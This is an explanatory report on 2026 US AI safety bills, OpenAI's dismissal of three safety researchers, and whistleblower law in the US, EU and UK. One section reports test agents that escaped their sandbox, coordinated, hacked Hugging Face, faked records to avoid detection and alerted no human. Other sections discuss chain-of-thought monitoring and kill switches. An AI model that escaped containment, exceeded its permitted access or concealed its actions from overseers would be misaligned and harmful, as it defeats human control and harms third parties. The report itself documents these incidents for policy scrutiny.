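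President Trump went further the next day, writing in one post that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In another he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that he would not stand in the way of AI. Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

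Johnson had a good case against haste. The House had four working days left before a six-week election recess, and a law on such a technical subject would probably have been bad if written in that time. But several of the bills had been introduced before the panic began. Lieu and Moran had introduced theirs in July, so voting on it would not have required drafting a law in a week.

The strength of the argument about China also depends on the proposal. It is strongest against a pause that binds only American companies, which is close to what Sanders wanted. Coxon himself acknowledged that a global race was a problem. The argument is much weaker against requiring companies to report dangerous incidents or to be able to switch a system off, since neither requirement would stop them from building better models. Johnson did not distinguish between these proposals in his remarks on CNN.

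The House left Washington without acting on any of the AI safety bills. The only AI-related bill Johnson planned to bring to the floor that week was about data centres.

### The White House accord and the New York hearing

The administration preferred voluntary measures. In early August it had introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before release, though industry observers doubted that the review had much force. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but a court could not punish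 it.

The accord still marked some movement from a president who had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier. It also gave legislators who did not want a statute an argument against passing one. Whether it changes how the companies behave will depend largely on what the auditors can see and whether they are allowed to publish it.

Coxon told a hearing of the New York City Council on 5 October that AI companies were "extremely reckless given the stakes". His resignation thread had said only that AI could kill everyone. He now thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and said this could end in extinction, according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*. He asked for frontier AI development to slow down so that computer scientists had time to improve their methods of control. The hearing could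 publicise his request, but a city council has little power over how companies in California train their models.

### The four main bills

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. The two senators wrote to congressional leaders in mid-September to ask for a vote, arguing that industry-led evaluations were no longer enough. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described the letter as part of an unusual burst of cooperation between the parties, though the two senators had worked together on AI since 2023. They were still asking for a vote when the House left for the election.

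Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, with a human in charge of the switch. It is the least demanding of the four proposals and the easiest to explain to voters. A switch would help only if someone noticed the problem in time and the system had not already copied itself elsewhere or bypassed the control, so the bill would work best alongside rules on monitoring. It stopped in the House, where Johnson controlled the floor.

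John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, was writing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had said in July that it would address catastrophic risks, and Klobuchar wanted it to require companies to work with government experts to test their models. This was potentially the most important of the four because Thune decided what reached the Senate floor. But in mid-September this bipartisan effort on testing and reporting catastrophic dangers still had no published text.

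The broadest bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would create a national framework for advanced models, including duties to report safety incidents. In exchange, its original preemption clause would have displaced many state safety requirements for AI developers. Preemption appeals to companies because they want a single set of rules.

Trahan's November rewrite would displace only weaker state laws, so Illinois could keep its annual audits even if the federal law required less. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, noted that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Those requirements come closer to addressing Coxon's main fear than anything else in the four bills, although they may have been added for other reasons.

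The rewrite makes the bill more acceptable to people who want strong state laws, and probably less acceptable to those who supported it because it would replace those laws. By the end of November, Trahan was considering going ahead without Obernolte.

All of these proposals lapse if Congress does not pass them before 3 January 2027. By November, the AI measure most likely to pass was a separate one to restrict chip exports. After a scandal involving Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding the restrictions to the annual defence bill. They fit Johnson's argument about China because they would slow China down while leaving American developers free to continue.

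### The election and the plans for 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In September, many Democrats had said they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won. Representative Joe Morelle of New York said it should be one of the top priorities of the next Congress, and Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had promised to make it a priority for his party.

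The result ends Johnson's control of the House floor and Thune's control of the Senate floor, but Trump can still veto bills. If he vetoed a safety bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override him. They would also need a few Republicans to bring the bill to a final vote in the Senate. A bill that only Democrats like, such as Sanders's pause, therefore has very little chance of becoming law before 2029. Democrats are also divided over the pause, since some prefer narrower duties to test models and report dangers.

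Some Republicans are willing to work on the subject. In November Moran joined two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, to launch an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which already has more than two dozen members. They plan to help write bills and, when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, to quickly work out what happened and inform the rest of Congress. A caucus is a voluntary group of members that can't subpoena a company or send a bill to the floor, so its influence will depend on the committees that can.

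Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed a select committee on AI in September, and Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. It would bring together responsibility for AI, which is now divided among committees on security, energy, employment and consumer protection. One lawmaker supported the idea because their own staff would not have to learn about AI. Jeffries had not ruled out a select committee by October, but the lobbying by incoming committee leaders began after the election. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

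Investigations face fewer obstacles than laws. A committee with a Democratic majority can demand documents and testimony without the votes of 60 senators or the president's signature, and might obtain the test results and internal messages that Coxon did not provide. Democrats have indicated that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas Congress would issue. But the party cannot issue subpoenas on its own until it takes over the committees in January.

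## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

Some of the internal messages that a congressional committee might demand have already reached the press. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published on 29 September, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They wrote that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

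The breach happened while OpenAI was testing new models on cybersecurity tasks. Hundreds of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers for information that would help them with a task. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) wrote that investigators had by then found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some faked records to avoid detection, and none alerted a human. Agents had first got past OpenAI's internet controls on 26 May. The company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued.

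The Times saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the employees sent their warnings. The claim that OpenAI added no safeguards in response is based on what the employees told the newspaper. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesman, said OpenAI took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but also recognised "a need to move faster".

Complaining about weak monitoring is not the same as predicting this attack, but OpenAI later supplied some evidence that better monitoring would have helped. On 29 October it said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That test was easier than detecting a live attack, because the people who built the monitors already knew what had happened.

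### How Congress learned of the warnings

Members of Congress had asked OpenAI about warnings seven weeks before the Times report. On 3 August, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). A week later, Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 23 questions. In the sixth, they asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that it was at risk of such an incident (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

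OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, and largely referred the members to its own publications and the outside investigations. Casar called the reply insufficient and listed nine matters it left open. His list did not include the question about warnings, which he raised again only after the Times reported the emails. In a letter of 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats wrote that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the warnings.

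OpenAI may have left them out without meaning to hide them, since its reply also left many other questions unanswered. But Congress learned more about the warnings from two employees who were not authorised to talk to reporters than it did from OpenAI. The omission shows how little a letter from the minority party can achieve. Casar had also asked Speaker Mike Johnson to hold public hearings with the chief executives. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* pointed out that only Johnson could make that happen.

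The Times did not name those two employees, and there is no good reason to assume they were among the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that week.

### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. One of their main concerns was the *chain of thought*, the text in which many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. People can read this text to catch a model that is planning to cheat or deceive. In 2025, they and leaders from several AI companies helped write a paper that urged the industry to preserve this ability. By the summer of 2026, some people in the industry were discussing new designs that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning.

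The fullest account, The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reports that Balesni and others at OpenAI then drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI also authorised him to speak about it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, and he later sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

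Korbak knew Greenblatt through the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out a limited inquiry, and had made Korbak METR's main technical contact. METR contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak talked with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside the company, Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access, while the vice president of research and safety wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

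On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks, the company opened an inquiry into the leak.

In late September OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called Korbak, Balesni and Wang into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) places the dismissals two days after the White House Accord,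 which makes the date 1 October.

A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to stop building models that are harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outsiders. OpenAI had dropped its old exit terms in 2024, and nothing seems to have stopped the three from criticising it in public.

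### The two accounts

OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. The table compares this statement and a spokeswoman's comments to the Journal with the researchers' letter, posts and interviews.

| Point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Korbak believes it was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor agents. Balesni believes they put safety above the company's near-term interests. | They broke policies on sensitive information. The decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out. |
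| The leak to The Information | They were not the source and do not know who was. The article undermined their own work. | It did not mention the leak in its statement. |
| Contact with outsiders | Talking to METR was Korbak's job. Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details. | Many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety groups. |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice. | It had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason. |
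| Wang's access to an executive's email | She received it for recruiting and later asked the company to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes. | The access itself was not a problem. |
| The rules | The company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation. | The policies were clear. |
| Evidence | Nobody told them in writing what they had mishandled. | It generally keeps employment matters private, but the breach of trust went beyond what their letter describes. |

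Much of both accounts could be true. Korbak may have sent a message that he believed was part of his job but that a company rule forbade. OpenAI may have had a real breach to punish and also been glad to lose three people who kept pressing for more outside access.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they have not seen the rules or the messages. OpenAI has not said what information it accuses the three of mishandling or who received it. Some of the Signal messages no longer exist, so neither side can use them as evidence, though OpenAI may have other evidence. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source, and someone else may have been.

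The explanation for Wang's dismissal is the hardest to follow. She says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, but the spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to something she did with the emails, but Wang says she shared nothing, and the company has not publicly said otherwise.

According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in the summer, and Pachocki signed it too. This is evidence that OpenAI did not simply purge employees who wanted to slow down. If OpenAI did punish the three for their views, it was more likely for acting on them, such as by working closely with outsiders, than for holding them.

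### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Wang wrote that they were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". She did not say whom she meant, but OpenAI had made another disputed dismissal that January.

According to press reports in February 2026, OpenAI had dismissed its vice president for product policy, who had opposed a planned mode that would let ChatGPT have sexual conversations with adults. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She said the accusation was false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

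If she sued for retaliation, she could easily show that she had objected to the product and then lost her job, but she would also have to show that she lost it because she objected. Most American employers may dismiss people for a poor reason or for none, as long as the reason isn't one that the law forbids. A court would therefore ask why the people who made the decision dismissed her. They might have believed a false accusation, or acted on a true one that they would have overlooked in someone who caused them less trouble. The company holds most of the evidence of their motives, such as personnel files and messages between executives.

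Employees usually have to rely on indirect signs of retaliation, such as a dismissal the day after a complaint. Timing is weak evidence in the case of safety researchers, because they raise concerns as part of their job. Whenever OpenAI dismissed Korbak, he would have recently objected to something. In October the company could also point to a published leak as a reason to investigate at that moment.

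Unequal treatment is better evidence. If other employees had used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker. The three researchers say that what they did was normal until that month, and a court could test this by ordering OpenAI to produce its records. Changes in OpenAI's explanation also matter, and a lawyer for Wang would ask about the email access. OpenAI could reply that the reasons it gave are compatible.

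The burden of proof can decide a case like this, so the burden that SB 53 puts on employers matters. Whether SB 53 or any other statute covers the three researchers is a separate question.

None of them appears to have filed a legal claim by the end of November. That is weak evidence about how strong a claim would be, because they had been out of work for only two months, and employees and companies often negotiate privately before anyone goes to court.

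### The House Democrats' letter and California's lawsuit

In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that they asked 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to continue the company's pause on work with its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

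The letter's questions were the right ones for the dispute, and only OpenAI could answer them. The company seems not to have answered publicly by the deadline or in the two weeks after it, though it may have replied privately. The signatories cannot force it to reply before January.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, arguing that the company's testing was a public nuisance and that its assurances about safety were deceptive. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and claims that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found.

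Although the suit is not about the dismissals, it could bring out the warnings that OpenAI left out of its reply to Congress, because the case concerns poor monitoring and an employee's email about that is obvious evidence. That may take a long time. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered earlier subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

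### OpenAI's interest in secrecy

The design of a new model is among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a competitor who learned how Astra worked could save months of research. Anthropic had promised METR more access than OpenAI did, but it also told its staff not to share model architectures with METR because they were too likely to leak. OpenAI's concern about such information was therefore normal for the industry.

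Secrecy can also help safety. Pachocki worried that public discussion of Astra's design might start a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Korbak and his colleagues similarly complained that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

The secret and the safety concern were about the same thing. An outside expert cannot judge whether people will still be able to read a model's reasoning without knowing something about how the model works. Balesni's solution was to remove the sensitive details and check with his managers. If he did that, he followed roughly the procedure a careful company would want. OpenAI had a fair complaint if he left too much in, but dismissal would be a harsh response to an honest mistake, and the company says it is "extremely forgiving" of those.

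Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. This is a little unfair, because a company can agree to show an evaluator certain files and still object when an employee sends others through a private app. The criticism would be stronger if OpenAI had no clear rule about which files could be shared with evaluators, and the researchers say it had none.

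### Are OpenAI's employees afraid to speak?

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang's warning that anyone who works closely with outside groups "could be next". This is second-hand evidence from people with a stake in the dispute. Better evidence is scarce because frightened employees are unlikely to admit their fear under their own names, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff from before and after the dismissals or figures on how many concerns they raise.

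There is still good reason to expect some effect on colleagues, who can't see OpenAI's evidence any more than the public can. They know that three people who worked with outside safety groups had to show investigators their phones and then lost their jobs, and that nobody has explained exactly which rule they broke. Even if each dismissal was justified, a cautious employee might respond by avoiding outsiders altogether. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing its rules on contact with outside groups, without discussing the three researchers.

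The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end outside assessment. Instead, on 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. The organisations will get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each is assessing.

The terms for talking to staff are much tighter. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches an assessor from Apollo Research, one of the four, the assessor must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another AI safety group, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none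 could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI said that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

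These terms give employees part of what the three had asked for, which was a clear rule. An approved employee can now talk to Apollo without wondering whether she will be fired for it. An employee who is not on the list and thinks OpenAI is ignoring a danger would have to tell the company that she wants to talk to Apollo.

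## What whistleblower laws cover in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

An OpenAI employee who doesn't want the company to know she is worried could write to a government agency or a member of Congress instead of the outside assessors. If OpenAI found out and fired her, no federal statute written for AI workers would protect her. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is meant to fill that gap. EU and British law already protect some reports of this kind, but their terms differ from each other and from the American ones.

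### What the federal bill would protect

The bill that Chuck Grassley and five other senators introduced in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 would forbid an employer to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish a *covered individual* for certain reports. Covered individuals include current and former employees and independent contractors. Almost anyone in business who pays for work is an employer under the bill, so it would also apply to a hospital that uses AI to read scans. Legal 500 describes covered individuals more narrowly, as people at AI companies.

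A covered individual could report two kinds of problem. One is an *AI security vulnerability*, a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI "by theft or other means". William Saunders's testimony about OpenAI's weak security closely fits this definition. The definition concerns people acquiring a model, so it would not clearly cover a model that breaks out of a test and attacks another company.

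An *AI violation* can be either a violation of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. A breach of a state law such as California's SB 53 would not count on its own.

The wording of Grassley's bill differs slightly from that of the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which lets federal employees report a danger itself. Under the bill, an employee reports the company's failure to respond to the danger. Suppose a tester finds that a model can disable a power grid and emails a federal agency the same day. The danger may be real, but the company has hardly had time to respond. She would be better protected if she told her manager first and he did nothing, although the bill doesn't indicate how long she should wait.

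Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee would not have to be right, but she would need a reasonable belief in what she reported. That is a little stricter than good faith, which is all Luskin wrote that employees need in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, because a sincere but far-fetched belief would not qualify.

The bill would protect an employee who reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports to her supervisor or a colleague with the authority to investigate. SB 53, by contrast, leaves open whether reports to Congress are protected. The bill would not protect reports to the press, the public or independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research.

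### Complaints, remedies and contracts

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The bill's procedure, including a burden of proof much like SB 53's, comes from the federal law that protects airline whistleblowers. If the Labor Department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

Under the bill, an employee could sue only after complaining to the Labor Department, and the airline law allows 90 days for that complaint. Had the bill been law, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026 would probably have had until 30 December to complain. The six-year limit that Legal 500 reports applies to the lawsuit, which must be filed within six years of the retaliation or three years of the employee learning the relevant facts, whichever comes first.

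If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. A researcher on $400,000 a year who won after eighteen months would receive $1.2 million in back pay. The bill does not mention equity, which is often most of an AI researcher's income. A court would have to decide whether to count lost shares as back pay and double them, or treat them as an ordinary loss.

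Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force an employee into private arbitration before she sought relief. OpenAI's old exit agreement could not have removed the protection for a report to Congress, but a general ban on public criticism would remain in force. Unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission rule behind the 2024 complaint about OpenAI, the bill also does not forbid companies from putting unenforceable clauses in contracts.

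### From introduction to the attempt at unanimous consent

The U.S. House has a companion bill that lists the same recipients, and Jay Obernolte is among its sponsors. Neither version has moved far. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, twenty-two groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for Grassley's bill. In June 2026, LegisLetter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, still showed no action beyond the referral to Cassidy's committee. Grassley and Chris Coons offered their amendment to the defence bill the same month.

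The House draft of the Great American AI Act contained its own whistleblower protections, but its authors split it into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December.

Grassley asked for unanimous consent on his bill in late September. Legal 500 reports the attempt but names no objector, and it is not established who objected or whether anyone did so on the floor. KUNC reported that senators of both parties blocked such requests that week. One of the blocked bills, Mark Warner's AI safety bill, is easy to confuse with Grassley's. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner's bill failed because of a Republican objection.

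An objection is still the most likely explanation for Grassley's failure. Before a request is made, party leaders normally ask every senator's office whether anyone objects, and a senator can stop a bill then without publicly giving a reason. The bill was still pending on 5 November. If it lapses in January, Grassley will have to reintroduce it as a member of the minority party.

### Objections to the bill

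Sayidali, Ganz and Koch want Congress to strengthen the bill but call it the strongest proposal so far. They credit the defence amendment with extending protection to contractors, but Grassley's original text already covers them. The bill probably does not cover a board member who is neither an employee nor a contractor, as Helen Toner was at OpenAI. It is strange to leave out such a director, who may see the evidence of a danger and of management's response to it.

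Employers can fairly complain that the bill is vague. It does not define an appropriate response, and the safety staff of an AI company may often disagree about what one is. Sayidali and colleagues answer that courts have applied the "substantial and specific" test to federal employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. In 2010, for example, a federal appeals court sided with a chief of the US Park Police who had warned that thinner patrols were making a parkway more dangerous. She could point to traffic accidents, but a court would have much less evidence to consider if an employee warned about what an unreleased model might do.

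The bill also does not create an office with the expertise to judge a report. Two other bills might help. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would run a voluntary programme and a national database for reports of AI flaws. NIST writes standards and does not punish companies, so an employee complaining that managers had ignored a flaw would still need to go elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act would go further by creating an under secretary of commerce for AI security and letting the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An employee could then report a lawful but dangerous project to someone with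 the power to stop it.

A specialist office would also reduce the risk to trade secrets. Grassley's bill would let an employee take the design of an unreleased model to any of the 535 members of Congress. Some members might reveal it, and the Constitution protects them from lawsuits over what they say in debate.

The employee also has reason to worry about liability for revealing trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who reveal trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. Someone who reported a danger that broke no law might not be immune. The bill would forbid her employer to punish her, but it does not make clear whether suing her over the secrets would count as punishment.

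### The EU directive and the AI Act

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects far more people than Grassley's bill. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former workers. Each member state has written the directive into its own law, so the details vary by country.

The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields. Since 2 August 2026 these have included breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. An EU employee must therefore connect her concern to a rule, which can leave out dangers that are legal. American law has a similar problem, but it matters less in the EU because the AI Act requires companies to address some of these dangers. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks of large-scale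 harm from those models. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An employee who believes that her company is ignoring a severe risk can often describe this as a breach of the Act.

An employee can't always rely on the EU's AI Act when reporting a concern. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, although its preamble says companies should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. So it is unclear whether an employee could have used the Act to report the weak monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not have helped the Google DeepMind researchers who resigned over military contracts.

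An employee may report within the company, to a national authority or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and attach documents. The office can then use an encrypted inbox to ask questions and report progress without learning who the person is. An anonymous report is often useless if nobody can ask its author follow-up questions.

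For about the first eight months, the office invited reports about the AI Act through the channel, but the directive did not yet protect people for making them. They had to rely on the office's promise of confidentiality, unless their report also concerned a field the directive already covered, such as data protection.

The directive can also protect disclosures to the press or public, which neither Grassley's bill nor SB 53 does. A person qualifies if she first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. She may go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. If her employer then punishes her, the employer has to prove that it did so for other, justified reasons. A disclosure that meets the directive's conditions does not count as unlawful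 disclosure of a trade secret.

### Protected disclosures in Britain

Britain has no whistleblower law specific to AI. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers in every industry if they reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows a listed kind of wrongdoing, as Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) explains. The list includes crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and dangers to anyone's health or safety. The danger need not involve breaking a rule, and a danger to one person is enough, compared with more than 50 under SB 53.

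Warnings about the distant future fit this law less well. British courts require a disclosure to contain enough specific facts to support the concern, so an opinion alone is not enough. The wrongdoing must also have happened, be happening or be likely to happen, and an appeal tribunal has read "likely" as more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent would seem to fail that test. She could reasonably argue that a company that exposes people to a 10 percent chance of death is already endangering them, but that argument would be new to a tribunal.

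The test gets stricter the further from her employer a worker takes the information. To tell her employer, she needs only the reasonable belief described above. To tell a *prescribed person*, usually a regulator but also a Member of Parliament, she must also reasonably believe that her information is substantially true. The rules are strictest for telling the press. Among other things, going public must be reasonable in the circumstances, and she normally must not be seeking personal gain.

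The government is consulting on changes to this law until 8 January 2027. It asks whether the listed kinds of wrongdoing capture AI's risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. The gap is probably widest for national security. Grassley's bill specifically describes poor security that would let a foreign state steal an advanced model. A worker in Britain who reported this would have to show that the company was breaching a legal obligation or that the theft endangered someone's health or safety, and might be unable to show either.

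Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) calls the consultation part of the most comprehensive review since 1998. Several of its other proposals could affect AI workers:

- The government might drop the "substantially true" requirement for reports to regulators.
- It sees a stronger case for protecting some self-employed people than for protecting volunteers. This could help freelance testers.
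- Private employers with 50 or more staff might have to maintain reporting procedures and follow up on disclosures, with civil penalties if they don't.

The government is not persuaded that Britain needs a central whistleblowing body. It suggests an AI tool to help workers find the right recipient among the more than 90 prescribed persons, but this won't help much if none of them is responsible for the danger a worker wants to report. It supports financial rewards, but only for information about economic crime. The government expects to respond in 2027, and nothing has changed yet.

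### Three cases under four laws

The table addresses whether each law would have protected what five former employees of AI companies are publicly known to have done, assuming the law was in force and covered their employer. Daniel Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang weeks later.

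| Law | Kokotajlo | Coxon | Korbak, Balesni and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | Probably not. Refusing to sign a contract is not a report, and he gave his warnings to the public. | No. He posted his warning on X. | Uncertain. Their warnings to managers might qualify, but conversations with METR would not. |
| SB 53 | Probably not, for the same reasons. It is also uncertain whether a governance researcher is a covered employee. | No. He posted his warning on X. | Uncertain. They very likely had the right kind of job, but the danger might not have met the law's threshold. |
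| EU law | Probably not. He said he had lost confidence in OpenAI, which is not a report of a breach. | Probably not. The law can protect public warnings, but he alleged no breach of EU law. | Uncertain. Making a model harder to monitor might breach the duty to reduce systemic risks. |
| UK law | Probably not. His public statements contained few specific facts. | Probably not. He needed no breach of law, but he gave few facts and went straight to the public. | Uncertain. Warnings within the company face the easiest test, but a tribunal would have to find that they were the main reason for the dismissals. |

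Under the federal bill, Kokotajlo could have signed the agreement, kept his equity and still told a senator about a specific danger, because the agreement could not have waived his right to do so. But he would have had to give up the freedom to criticise OpenAI in public, which he refused to do.

Coxon had no claim under any of these laws, since nobody has reported that Anthropic punished him. He therefore did not need a whistleblower law to give his warning, the most widely read by an AI insider so far, and a stronger law would not have made the warning more specific.

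The three researchers are the people these laws might have helped. Their case would depend on OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them. Under both American measures, OpenAI would bear much of the burden of proof, so the missing Signal messages could hurt the company. In Britain, the missing messages would be more likely to hurt the researchers, because a report must be the main reason for a dismissal there, not just one of several.

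### Do protections and rewards increase reporting?

Evidence from other industries is stronger for rewards than for legal protection. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Senator Grassley's office (2026) said whistleblowers helped recover $5.3 billion under this law in the 2025 fiscal year. That shows their information is valuable, but not how many would have come forward without a reward.

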